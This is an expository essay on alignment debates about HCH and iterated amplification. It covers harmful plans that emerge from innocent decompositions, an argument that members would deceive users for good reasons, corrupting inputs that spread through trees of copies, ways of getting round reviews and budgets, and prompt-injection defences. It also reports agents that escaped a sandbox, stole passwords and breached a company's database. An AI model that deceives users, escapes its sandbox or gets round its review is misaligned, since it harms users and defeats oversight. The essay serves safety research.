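Yudkowsky objected that a collection of aligned agents need not behave in an aligned way. Christiano replied that he was optimistic for a different reason, that nothing in the system pushes it towards misalignment. But he also saw that selection inside the group could push it that way.

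Members pass on ideas, phrases and ways of working in the questions they ask and the replies they give. Those that get passed on more become more common, whether or not they help anyone. Suppose members who receive one piece of advice each pass it to 1.1 others on average, while members who receive a second piece each pass it to 0.9. After ten levels, there are about 2.6 recipients of the first piece for each original recipient, and about 0.35 of the second. After 100 levels, the figures are nearly 14,000 and about 0.00003.

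The simplest pattern of this kind is a chain letter: "To be safe, ask two copies to check this, and tell them to do the same." Conscientious members might well comply, and the number of checkers would then double at every level until the budgets ran out. This would waste a lot of work, but it would not be directed at any goal.

Christiano was more concerned that patterns might become powerful consequentialists, which choose actions for their effect on some goal. A crude example would be an argument that one cause matters more than anything else and that anyone who accepts this should persuade other members. Each member who passed it on could believe that she was helping.

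One commenter on a later paper about HCH compared such patterns to attractors, which are states that a system returns to after a small disturbance. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes people into passing it on would be a poor attractor, because a slightly miscopied version would no longer work. The commenter expected successful patterns to look like ordinary human nature, but more extreme. Anxiety might be one such pattern, because a member who reads a garbled warning can still write a complete and more alarming one.

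Wentworth, the critic of problem factorisation, similarly argued that selection works on people regardless of what they intend, and he saw no reason why imitations of people would be exempt.

The strength of this selection is hard to estimate. According to Shah's summary, selection among ideas in a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people should be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans. But a tree in which everyone asks ten questions reaches that size after 100 levels, so an idea can pass through only about 100 members on its way down, vastly fewer than the number of generations in evolution. The members also begin as copies of one person and differ only in what they have read, which leaves less variety to select from. The billion-member tree described earlier has only ten levels, though a hundred rounds of iterated amplification would produce a tree with 100.

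Two features of a real system might help. If nobody can overwrite anything, a pattern can travel only through questions and replies, so a record of the run will contain its whole route. The "person" at each node would probably be a group of researchers with software and written rules, and such a group may be harder to sway than one individual.

### Innocent steps that add up to a harmful plan

Harm can also come from splitting a question into parts that each sound like what a helpful assistant should ask. In Christiano's example, a member deciding how to act asks one copy, "What does the user want?" The copy describes the user's values, and the member then asks another copy, "What behaviour is best according to those values?"

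Suppose the user asks for help with a new metro line. The copy who gets the first question honestly lists what the user wants from the line and turns the list into a scoring rule. A plan gets 100 points if the line opens and loses one point for every million pounds it goes over budget. The member receives this rule as a pointer, [green], and asks the next copy which plan is best according to [green].

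That copy spawns others to propose plans and estimate scores. Two of the plans are:

- Show the user the design and let her decide. The copies think there is a 70% chance that she will go ahead, so this plan scores 70.
- Sign binding contracts before she sees the design. The line will then certainly open, at an extra cost of £2 million in fees, so this plan scores 98.

The tree recommends signing the contracts. The copy who wrote [green] described the user's wishes about the metro accurately, but she didn't think to add that the user wants to make the decision herself. The copies who estimated the scores got them right. The last copy compared 70 with 98. Together, the copies produced a plan to take the decision away from the user, though none of them wanted to do that.

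A bigger search is more likely to find a plan that gains points by getting round the user. If one plan in 10,000 does this, a person who considers five plans has only about a 0.05% chance of meeting one, while a tree that covers a million plans will find about 100. These will tend to rank near the top, because the user's freedom to refuse lowers the other plans' scores.

Real agents have also taken a harmful route to a harmless goal. In 2026, engineers directed OpenAI agents to solve a set of test problems. The agents escaped their closed environment, stole passwords and broke into a production database at the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. They weren't a designed tree, so the incident is weak evidence of how members working in small steps would behave.

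In a detailed analysis of Christiano's approach, William Saunders traced the problem with the two questions to the decomposition itself, which yields an action optimised for an approximate model of the user's values. That model could be wrong in ways that matter. To avoid this, a member has to know that splitting the task this way is dangerous, so Saunders concluded that corrigible decomposition requires an understanding of AI safety concepts. A member who is kind and careful but lacks that understanding may have no reason to object to either question.

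Christiano agreed that "being sensible" is not enough. He thought it conceivable that a sufficiently paranoid person could manage it with what people know today. But he expected it to go well mainly because he thought researchers would learn more about which kinds of optimisation make a system incorrigible, which he regarded as an important open theoretical problem. If he was right, anyone who built such a tree before solving that problem would be relying on its members to recognise a danger that nobody can yet describe exactly.

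One reader asked Saunders what else a member could do, since any helpful agent seems to be trying to serve someone's values, whether or not it asks about them outright. Another reader suggested hard limits that would forbid certain actions however well they scored. In the metro case, a rule against signing anything without the user's consent would have been enough, but somebody has to think of each such rule in advance.

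*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a different target for the system, something like the rating from 1 to 5 that its operator would give an action if she had just seen it. An honest description of the plan to sign the contracts would presumably get a 1. The operator doesn't need to list all her values beforehand, because she would notice at once that she was losing control of the decision. This works much less well for plans she can't understand, so the original problem of supervision returns.

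Zhu's FAQ also has a simpler example, in which members lose track of the purpose of their work. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing views, and another group takes on that task without knowing what it is for. The second group counts every view three times, which raises the reported total but not the revenue.

If the second group had known about the revenue, any member could have seen that this was pointless. So part of the remedy is to send the purpose along with the task. This is easy in a tree with pointers, where the question can read "Increase the number of views, for the purpose described in [red]." But members then have to open [red] and think about it, and they have a reason not to, because the software lets them reuse decisions made with closed pointers.

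The FAQ describes a related risk, that an assistant might persuade the operator of almost anything, one step at a time, while reasoning only in ways she approves of. Zhu thought this could be a severe problem but not a fatal one, partly because a very clever human assistant could do the same by accident.

### When members understand and deceive anyway

The AI safety researcher Joe Collman argued that even members who understand what they are doing could act against the user, and for good reasons. In his view, HCH is an agent rather than a tool, because it faithfully does what a person would do and a person is an agent. It will therefore lie, manipulate or decline to answer wherever that person would if she had the same enormous resources and time to think.

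Suppose the member at the top is asked "What is the capital of France?" but somehow knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. She will reply "42", and most people would want her to. In a less exotic case, members may think of a question whose answer would do a thousand times more good than the answer to the user's question, and they may answer that one instead.

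Collman thought that a person's behaviour in one situation does not prove what she would do with vastly greater means. He therefore objected to the usual reassurance, which is to choose a person who would never manipulate anyone. He compared it to assuming that someone given a trillion dollars would do only what she does now. Her values might stay the same while the actions that serve them changed a great deal.

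The writer Collman was criticising replied that the tree only has to be a first research assistant. It could meekly work on whatever people asked, including poor questions, and help them design something better. Collman had no objection to a meek assistant, but he hadn't seen an argument that imitating a person would produce one. People trust the imitation because it does what the person would do, but a meek imitation would have to act differently from her whenever she would have had a good reason to disobey.

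He also didn't think restricting the replies would help much. If software blocks "42", the member will look for a permitted reply that conveys the same message, because she still cares about the same things. He warned that good reasons to disobey could appear quite suddenly, for instance when people ask for the last piece of information they need to build a much more powerful AI system, which is the kind of question the research assistant is meant to answer.

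Collman's argument is convincing for members who know what is at stake, but many members of a tree wouldn't know. Someone asked only for the smallest element of [purple] sees no opportunity to save the world. Showing members less therefore makes deliberate deception harder, but it also makes accidental harm harder for any member to spot.

### What can be checked in advance

Checking a program before running it would be much safer, but Rice's theorem limits what such checks can do. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no general test can always decide correctly whether a given program has it.

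The metro example shows why. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P to the end and then signs the contracts. The new program signs them only if P stops, so a perfect test of whether a program signs the contracts could be used to determine whether P stops, which no general test can do.

The theorem is about arbitrary programs, but people can prove a great deal about particular ones. For example, they can prove that merge sort works on every possible list without running it on each one. The theorem would not apply to a tree that ran only programs with such proofs, but that tree would lose much of the flexibility that makes it attractive. People would also need a precise definition of "harm to the user" before they could prove that a program causes none.

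Checking the members does not replace checking the program, because a model that correctly handles every case of a universal machine, as Schuurmans's did, will run harmful and harmless programs equally well.

Limiting how long a program can run removes the impossibility. If every run must end after 10⁹ operations, a tester can run the program in isolation and see what it does. But each run covers only one input, and there can be too many inputs to test. An input of 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 40 trillion years.

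Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved a similar result for agents that someone has tampered with. He designed an agent with five separate goals in strict order of priority:

1. Defer to the human.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the assigned task.

Nayebi proved that this agent stays corrigible under certain assumptions, and that any agents it creates do too if they inherit the same goals. But an attacker could overwrite the goals. He also showed that no program can decide, for every modified agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. His proof builds an agent that does one forbidden thing if a given program stops, and otherwise does nothing.

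The result matters for trees because members' good intentions don't automatically carry over to a program they run. Such a program is like a new agent whose goals nobody has checked. Nayebi argues that existing oversight schemes, including iterated amplification and debate, can't certify that an arbitrary agent will be safe forever. He leaves three options: restrict which agents people may build, accept guarantees that hold only with some probability, or rely on several layers of incentives, detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to accept the restriction, but it seems more realistic for a tree, whose designers already decide what members can do and how long they can work.

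He finds the problem tractable for a limited number of steps. He claims that a randomised test can decide in polynomial time whether the agent is safe within that limit, provided the limit grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the agent's description. The test can also keep the agent's weights private.

This seems too strong as stated, because his definition of "safe" requires the probability of misbehaviour to be exactly zero. An agent might set 100 switches at random and misbehave only if the settings solve a certain logic puzzle. To decide whether this agent is safe, the test has to decide whether the puzzle has a solution, and most computer scientists doubt that any fast method can do this for all such puzzles. Repeated trials can support a weaker claim. If an agent gets through 3,000 independent runs without misbehaving, a tester can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves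 less than once in 1,000 runs, at least on inputs like those in the trial.

### Budgets, restricted questions and review

Budgets also limit how much searching a tree can do. Zhu's FAQ suggests starting with a question-answering system that has so little time to reflect that it couldn't do anything dangerous without its overseer recognising it. Nobody knows how short that time must be. A search could also get round such a limit in meta-execution, which saves a state after each decision for use in the next. If the search ran out of operations, it could leave its progress in the saved state and continue later, so designers would also have to restrict what the state may contain.

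Designers could also restrict the questions, for example by forbidding "What is best according to [green]?" and anything like it. But a very small set of permitted questions can be enough to run any program. Hubinger's construction for plain-text trees uses only two forms of question about the tape, and *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* suggests that other short lists would also be enough. A ban might still prevent many accidents, since members who mean well won't look for ways around it.

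Some restrictions would have serious drawbacks. One proposal was to have members decline questions about politics and about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. A critic replied that people would then get no help with moral and social progress. An adversary or a possible partner might also confront people with problems in decision theory, which they would have to solve without the members' help.

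The most developed remedy is to have members review the tree's own work. Christiano set it out in 2019 in a post called *Universality and consequentialism within HCH*, and the Alignment Newsletter summarises the design. It has two parts, each of which uses the other:

- **Filtered-HCH** answers questions as HCH does, with the help of copies of itself. Before it returns an answer, it sends a transcript of the work to Filter. If Filter finds a problem, Filtered-HCH returns the symbol ⟂ instead of the answer.
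- **Filter** asks Filtered-HCH for the best argument that the transcript is problematic. It then asks whether, given that argument, people should treat the transcript as problematic. It does this three times and takes the majority verdict.

The members who did the original work trusted the messages they received, while the reviewers treat the same messages as untrusted. Christiano hoped that a malicious computation would have to contain, in some sense, the knowledge of why its attack on the system could work. If the reviewers have all the knowledge the computation contains, they will also understand why the attack could work, and will block it.

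Suppose a computation goes bad at random with probability ε, and a review, which takes k times as much computation, goes bad with probability kε. The verdict is wrong only if at least two of the three reviews fail, which has a probability of roughly k²ε², ignoring a factor of three. If ε is one in a million and k is 10, that is about one in ten billion. If k is 1,000, it is about one in a million, which is no better than having no review. So a review can't take too much more computation than the work it checks. Voting suits review well, because "Is there a problem?" has a yes-or-no answer.

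This calculation assumes that failures are random, but an input that reliably corrupts every member who reads it would also corrupt the reviewers. Christiano seems to have hoped that a group of reviewers too small to run a malicious computation could still detect some part of it, because the people carrying it out are well-meaning. Shah wrote that he particularly didn't understand this part, and that it would help to have a concrete example of malicious optimisation in a tree whose members see only safe inputs.

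The plan to sign the metro contracts is a fair test of the filter, although nothing in it is malicious. A reviewer who reads the whole transcript could point out that the plan wins only because it stops the user from refusing. To make that argument, she has to think to ask what the user can still refuse, which is the kind of knowledge Saunders said the members needed in the first place.

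## Attacks on members, and the price of showing them less

A reviewer is a copy of the members whose work she checks, so an input that turns them against the user will probably turn her too. Christiano hoped to prevent this by showing each member so little that no such input could reach any of them. Wei Dai replied that a member who sees so little can't tell what would help the user. They never settled the disagreement, and engineers now face a similar problem when they build AI agents that read strangers' emails and web pages.

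### Why a vote can't stop an attack

An attack is an input that makes a normally cooperative member stop cooperating. For a person, it might be a misleading philosophical argument or a threat.

Voting protects a tree only when its members fail independently. Suppose three members, all copies, read the same argument for sabotaging the work. If it persuades one of them, it persuades them all, so the vote for sabotage would be unanimous whether there were three members or a thousand.

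In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) describes how an attack could spread when the first member to fall for it puts it into her own questions and replies, where other members will read it. An outsider may have planted the attack in the original question, or a member may come across it by chance. Chance encounters become more likely as the tree grows. If one message in a trillion is an attack, a tree that exchanges a billion messages has about a 0.1% chance of containing one, while a tree that exchanges 10¹⁵ will contain about a thousand.

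A tree may also find attacks by searching. If it looks through a million plans for the one that members rate highest, it may pick a plan that exploits a flaw in their judgement. A model that learns to imitate people will also learn their weaknesses.

### Splitting questions until they are safe

Security amplification means combining many agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Christiano's argument that a tree can do this starts from some measure of how complex a question is. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single member, and k⁰ the complexity at which questions become too simple to split any further. The argument then runs:

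1. Members can split every question more complex than k⁰ into strictly simpler ones.
2. k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, so the simplest questions are all safe.
3. So the group can split any question of complexity kᴬ or more until every piece is simpler than kᴬ.
4. No piece is an attack, so the simplest attack on the group must be more complex than kᴬ.

The next round builds a group whose members are groups, which should raise the threshold again. Christiano hoped that after enough rounds any remaining attack would be too complex for anyone to find. The argument also depends on cooperative members forming a cooperative group, which the metro contracts show is not guaranteed.

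A member can't safely split a dangerous question if she has to read it first, so the argument depends on meta-execution, where she sees only a short sentence and some pointers she hasn't opened.

Christiano gave the example of a person who fails whenever she reads or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this flaw, so nobody can screen for the phrase. In meta-execution, one member sees only "the sentence with list of words [red]", and others each see a single word. A member might still come up with the phrase while working out what the sentence means, so members randomly vary their wording. An attacker then has to create a situation in which members will probably write the phrase themselves, which is much harder than sending it. If the phrase comes up by chance in one branch, voting can deal with the failure. The method can't protect someone who fails at a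 common phrase such as "one more".

Persuasive arguments are harder to make harmless, because somebody has to judge whether they are sound. Members could judge an argument in the abstract, by asking whether [red] follows from [blue] and [green]. Other members could then look at the record of that judgement and ask whether the argument ought to have convinced anyone. Christiano noted that further rounds of review would never expose an argument if it was convincing, the record of its evaluation was also convincing, and so on at every level. He couldn't construct a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that such an argument would count as an attack, since a good argument would also survive every review.

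He later added a note saying that meta-execution clearly can't achieve security amplification on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

### Measuring complexity

Christiano measured a question's complexity by how unlikely it is to come up. Imagine a person who picks questions at random by various methods, none of them malicious. Sometimes she types random letters, sometimes she asks about an event in her life, and sometimes she divides all possible questions into categories and flips coins to choose among them. Let µ(Q) be the probability that she picks the question Q. Its complexity is

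k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A question with a probability of one in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits, and one with a probability of one in a million has about 20. If the simplest attack has a complexity of 20 bits, she would have to pick about a million questions to come across it.

Half the time, she uses one particular method. She picks a random question, imagines a tree working on it, and takes one of the subquestions at random. This makes a subquestion more likely if many different questions lead to it. "When did [a] happen?" could come from "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or from "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" If each question leads to N subquestions, then the probability of a subquestion Q′ satisfies

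µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

where Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to it. The 2 is there because she uses this method half the time, and the N because she takes one subquestion out of N.

Q′ is simpler than Q₁ if it is more probable. The formula guarantees this as long as Q₁ makes up less than 1/(2N) of the sum in the brackets. With 16 subquestions, 1/(2N) is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵. So someone who sees only the subquestion must have less than a one-in-32 chance of guessing the original question, which means each subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original.

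For example, suppose 100 questions lead to the same subquestion, each with a probability of one in a billion. Their probabilities add up to one in ten million, and dividing by 32 gives one in 320 million. The subquestion is at least three times as likely as any one of those questions, which makes it at least 1.6 bits simpler. If only ten questions lead to it, the formula gives one in 3.2 billion, which is too low to guarantee that the subquestion is simpler.

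The argument allows for any question an attacker might write, even one she has chosen deliberately, because the tree splits the question and only the pieces that members read have to be ordinary.

However, the 5-bit condition conflicts with one remedy for members who lose track of the purpose of their work, which was to send the purpose along with the task. A member who opens the pointer and reads the purpose can often guess the original question. The condition therefore requires the tree to discard largely the same information that helps her do the right thing.

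Christiano said of his own definition, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use". He thought a better account would need a way of splitting questions so that any small set of them leads mostly to questions outside the set. Otherwise, an attacker could presumably keep part of the tree cycling among a few strange questions that are rare everywhere else.

### How simple is simple enough

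The argument fails if the simplest attack is simpler than the simplest useful question. Christiano considered a thoughtful AI researcher briefed on every known danger. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random questions would not contain an attack on her, and "pretty unsafe" assuming this for numbers like 10³⁰, but he didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. On his measure, this puts the simplest attack somewhere between about 27 and 100 bits, a wide range based on his intuition.

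People could test the lower figure. Christiano estimated that someone who writes a question every 30 seconds in working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He suspected that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as a random search. If so, ten people could do the equivalent of 100 million random questions in three weeks to five years, though they could never reach 10³⁰. He would have been surprised if they found an attack on a careful person, and he thought they could probably train her to withstand it if they did.

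Saunders worked out how much a member could read within these limits. A low-bandwidth member sees only very short inputs, from a fixed and finite set. A high-bandwidth member sees long ones and might have between 15 minutes and a day to read them. For a low-bandwidth member, the two figures correspond roughly to these amounts:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
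| Ordinary English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Ordinary text allows more words because most sequences of words never occur in it.

If a member can receive only 10⁸ possible inputs, someone could record the member's reply to each one in a lookup table for software to consult. 500 people could do this in one year if each recorded 200,000 replies. So Saunders argued that anyone who doubts that software could do a task by consulting such a table, however many times, should also doubt that low-bandwidth members could do it.

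Saunders thought many readers had missed this. They imagined high-bandwidth members, who resemble a large team of sensible people, and found the idea plausible. They then took Christiano's optimism as further support, although Christiano thought the version with low-bandwidth members was the most likely to work. In that version, Saunders wrote, people first have to work out how to reason explicitly in tiny steps, and AI then learns those steps, so it doesn't really learn to reason from humans.

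### What a member who sees little can't do

Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, applied his translation argument to helpfulness. He thought that people's understanding of how to help someone, and how to keep that person in control, is probably like a translator's skill, which works only on whole sentences. If so, splitting a task into tiny pieces loses that understanding, just as it loses the translator's skill.

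He tried to describe what he does when he is being helpful. He forms a picture of the user, uses it to interpret the request, and looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. He couldn't explain how he does much of this. Alex Zhu added the case of an awkward friend who takes slips of paper on dates and reads replies from them when he can't think of anything to say. It is easy to explain why the friend should leave the slips at home, but much harder to explain what is wrong with them in a way that would stop him from making similar mistakes.

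Wei Dai expected low-bandwidth members to take requests too literally. Language is full of ambiguity, and people with a shallow grasp of it often miss a sentence's second meaning. He asked how a tree would interpret a sentence that describes "some of the undisciplined children in his class" as unable to sit still for long. The sentence can mean that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the undisciplined ones generally were.

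Christiano sketched an answer in which members would try each of the 19 ways to divide the 20-word sentence in two. For each division, they would ask for the likely meanings of both halves, and then how plausible each combination was. He thought they would find the first meaning this way, but would have to go much deeper to find the second, perhaps by searching a very large collection of text for similar sentences. Most people who notice the second meaning do so without any of this work.

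Christiano had already accepted that a tree might forget French and have to relearn it from the outside world. Wei Dai raised two objections to having it relearn helpfulness the same way. First, if low-bandwidth members contribute little except the ability to follow literal instructions, engineers might as well use ordinary machine learning to teach a model about helpfulness. Second, the people outside the tree have the same weaknesses as the people in it. Long questions might corrupt them, and the tree would then learn a corrupted idea of helpfulness, but short questions wouldn't give it the information it needs. He concluded that there was no safe way to teach corrigibility, or at least none that was clear to him.

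### Christiano's answers

Much of the long discussion below Wei Dai's post was about what "corrigible" means. Wei Dai gave the example of an AI that he asks to make money and that secretly hacks into his bank because it doesn't know he would object. Christiano called this incompetence and thought a competent agent would easily avoid it. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible only if it kept the hack secret so that the user couldn't correct it. Being incorrigible in this sense takes a deliberate act, so he thought it was easier to rule out than mistakes.

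Wei Dai then added a note to his post saying that he had used the word differently from Christiano. The problem remains with either meaning, because a user whose AI has robbed a bank is not much better off if the AI meant well. Christiano's plan therefore also requires the tree to become competent enough that its mistakes are small and people can correct them. Christiano agreed that Wei Dai's concerns applied to that part of the plan too.

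He hoped to find a core for reasoning that starts out poor at understanding users and noticing ambiguity, gets better at both as the tree grows, and never begins to work against the user. He agreed that a small core could not detect ambiguity reliably by itself. He called Wei Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work.

Saunders suggested that members could do most of their thinking in advance. The limit applies to what a member reads while the tree is running, so AI researchers could spend years training her beforehand. They could write a manual on how splitting a task can go wrong, and test her with questions that might lead her into a mistake.

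This helps in some cases. The question that led to the metro contracts, "What behaviour is best according to [green]?", is only a few words long, so a low-bandwidth member can learn to refuse it. Christiano recommended asking instead what one should do, given that [green] is one's best guess about the user's values. This reminds the member that her information is uncertain and that the values belong to someone else, who may want to correct her. But a member who has to decide whether a particular contract takes a choice away from the user needs to know more about the contract and the user than fits into ten words.

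Wei Dai doubted that such training could amount to more than a hand-written algorithm. He said members who can't use their natural understanding of people would act as "human transistors", and asked why engineers shouldn't run the algorithm on a computer instead. Christiano gave two reasons. First, an algorithm might work but be far too slow, and iterated amplification could train a fast model to approximate it. Second, even on very short inputs, a person can do much more than anything programmers could write by hand. He thought the first reason was more important, but accepted that it applies equally to a system with no people in it.

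### Instructions or judgement

One commenter summed up the problem as members who are either too simple to be helpful in a sophisticated way or clever enough for an attack to work on them. More exactly, the designers of a tree have two choices:

- **Members only follow instructions.** The tree then does whatever its program makes it do, so its safety depends entirely on the program. Somebody has to know that the program is safe before the members run it.
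- **Members use their judgement.** They can then notice harm that nobody foresaw when writing the instructions. But the tree's safety depends on their judgement, and an input that corrupts it can turn every copy that reads it.

Neither choice is hopeless. People can prove things about particular programs, though they would first need a precise definition of harm. Members with good judgement can resist most arguments, but in a very large tree they would have to resist every argument that might come up.

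As a middle position, members could use their judgement only on inputs too short to contain an attack. Christiano originally hoped this would work, but it requires an input length at which members understand enough to be helpful and are still safe. Saunders asked in the discussion whether such a length exists, and nobody could say. Ought's film-review experiment is weak evidence that it doesn't. Its judges saw whole claims and quotations, more than the ten words or so that Christiano felt safe with, and still missed things that were obvious to anyone who had read the review.

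For some tasks, tiny inputs may be enough. Christiano played a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports this with claims about lines and angles, until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. He found that the honest debater could win quite easily. A reader objected that this works only when people can explain the difference. Most people can tell two similar faces apart in photographs without being able to say how.

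Another idea is that a small tree of high-bandwidth members could work out the instructions, and a much larger tree of low-bandwidth members could then follow them. The small tree would be less likely to encounter an attack because it reads less. One commenter imagined that a tree of 10²⁰ members would probably fail while one of 10¹⁵ would not, and that the smaller one would be enough to write good instructions. Another pointed out that an attack that did reach the small tree could end up in the instructions and corrupt the people who checked them.

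This seems the most promising idea in these discussions, because people would have time to study the instructions before anyone used them. But nobody knows how large a tree would be needed to write them, or how large a tree could safely be.

In a later discussion, a participant recalled that Christiano was still evenly divided between the two kinds of member. An AI safety researcher in the same exchange thought that a system with low-bandwidth members probably could not compete with other AI systems, and preferred to filter out strange inputs instead. Interest then faded. One reader who searched the forum LessWrong for security amplification and meta-execution found only one passing mention in three years.

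### Keeping instructions apart from untrusted text

Engineers have since returned to the problem because of prompt injection, in which an AI agent mistakes text it reads for an instruction from its user. An agent that manages someone's email, for example, has to read messages from strangers, which may contain such text. A group of agents built on one model shares that model's weaknesses, as a tree of copies does.

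*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two language models. The first sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. The second reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can't take any action. Ordinary software runs the program and passes the results between steps.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. The first model writes three steps: find the email, have the second model extract the address, and send the report there. The first model never sees the email, so nothing in the email can add a fourth step. The address could still be wrong, so the software tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. It can block the last step if the recipient isn't allowed to read the report.

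This design is close to meta-execution, because the first model handles the address much as a member handles a closed pointer. It is also a new middle position. Christiano wanted to limit how much any member reads, while this design limits only what the model that reads strangers' text can do, so the first model can still use all its judgement on the user's request.

The loss of usefulness was modest. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that handle things like email, banking and travel, the system solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended system solved 84%. The guarantee covers the agent's actions and where data goes, but not whether the second model's answers are true. The design is also poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because the first model has to write its program before either model has read the email.

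Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs based on one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so their designs gain security by restricting an agent to particular tasks. They illustrate the designs with case studies but do not measure how well they work.

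One of the six closely resembles a small tree. A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a short answer in a fixed form, and another step combines the answers. If the AI mediator worked this way, each copy would read one of the 1,000 opinions and reply only "supports" or "opposes". An opinion containing an attack could then change only one of the 1,000 answers, because no other copy would read it.

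This protection depends on having many separate documents. If the members have to judge a single transit plan, any member who assesses the whole plan has to read much of it, so an attack in the plan could reach them all. Taking away their ability to act wouldn't help much either, because the user wants their opinion of the plan, and the attack only has to change that opinion.

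## Training one model to replace the tree

Even a tree that no attack could reach would be far too large to run, so Christiano's plan replaces it with a distilled model. Researchers have made this work on toy problems and built part of such a system for summarising books. But the trained model may differ from the tree in ways that are hard to notice, and nobody can run the whole tree to check. Audits and debates take less work, but each has weaknesses.

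### What one answer would cost

In the ten-level tree, 1.1 billion members each think for a day. At $100 a day, one answer would cost about $111 billion. It would arrive after about ten days if every member sent all her questions at once. If each member waited for one reply before asking her next question, only one person would be working at any time, and the answer would take three million years.

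When Christiano guessed that this tree might get as far as general relativity, cousin_it asked him to describe a typical day for people at each level, but got no reply in the thread. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, by Alex Zhu, partly answers the question for a similar case, in which people who know no calculus have to build a rocket. They would accumulate knowledge in a shared memory, each working on it much as an ant works for its colony. Zhu admitted that he was still confused about the details.

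Zhu also estimated how much thinking a hard discovery might take. He supposed that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ makes a person 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need two billion years. The ten-level tree provides less than a six-hundredth of that time, so it would need three more levels. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that a tree large enough to make up for its members' limits might be far larger than the one Christiano had in mind.

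### One person's work per example

During distillation, the current model answers the person's subquestions immediately, so each training example takes one day of one person's work, no matter how deep a tree the model has learned to imitate. If each round of training uses 100,000 examples, ten rounds take a million person-days, less than a thousandth of the work in a single run of the tree. The finished model can then answer new questions in seconds.

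Christiano and colleagues reduced the person's share further by training a second model, the predictor, to do her part. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The person answers some questions with the model's help, and software records what she asks and how she uses the replies.
2. The predictor learns from these records to split questions and combine replies as she does.
3. The predictor and the model together answer many more questions.
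4. The model learns to give those answers directly.

The person only has to demonstrate how to split a question and combine the replies. But she can't give all her demonstrations at the start, because the model's replies change as it improves, and the predictor has to learn how she would respond to the new ones.

Because the processes overlap, the rounds have no sharp boundaries. The model keeps practising easy questions while it learns harder ones, and any improvement on the easy ones gives it better answers to copy on the hard ones. The designers also have to train the model on every kind of subquestion the person might ask, since it will probably answer badly if it has rarely seen that kind before.

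### Copying answers or earning approval

The model can learn by copying the amplified system's answers, or it can propose its own answers and have that system score them. Christiano thought a model trained on scores could probably become as capable as its learning algorithm allowed, while one trained to copy probably could not.

Zhu's FAQ describes combining copying with scoring. Copying gets the new model started, but most of the assurance that it is safe comes from the scoring. The amplified system judges the model's actions and questions it about its reasons. Separate teams look for situations that might lead the model to misbehave.

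For this to work, the judge has to be more capable than the model it judges. If A is the current model, the new model should be stronger than A but much weaker than amplified A. Zhu describes each round as two steps forward and one step back.

Copying tends to keep the new model below the upper limit, because the model learns only from answers that the amplified system gave. Training on scores offers less protection, because the model may find answers that the amplified system would never have written, including some that score well only because the system misjudges them. Zhu doesn't explain how to measure how far the model is below the limit, so the people in charge might not notice when the model reaches it.

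### The toy problems of 2018

The experiments by Christiano and colleagues used copying alone. Besides applying a permutation many times, the model had to solve four other kinds of problem:

- work out the value of a variable from a chain of up to 64 definitions;
- add up a function over every input that fits a pattern, such as all six-digit strings of 0s and 1s that begin with 0;
- find the distance between two points in a network with up to 64 points and 128 one-way links;
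- find the label of the group that a point belongs to, when only one point in each group has a label.

The problems grew from size 8 to size 64, increasing each time the model matched at least 85% of its training answers. Following the decompositions directly would have been inefficient on all five tasks. For example, the sum over a pattern with six free digits splits into two sums with five free digits each, and so on down to 64 separate lookups. The model learned to give the total without these steps.

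For distances, the hand-written algorithm broke the rule that every question must lead to smaller ones. To find the first step from x to y, it gave the model that same question. It then took a second candidate, either another answer from the model or a random neighbour of x, and kept whichever the model estimated to be closer to y. This let the model improve on its own guesses gradually, and it worked in the experiment.

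### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested decomposition with real text and people. They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, to summarise books averaging over 100,000 words. Software cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary remained, usually after three levels of combining. The same model did every task, and it also saw summaries of earlier parts of the book.

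A worker took more than 13 hours to read a whole book and write a summary, over 50 times as long as one task inside the tree. In the time the workers needed for 100,000 of those tasks, they could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

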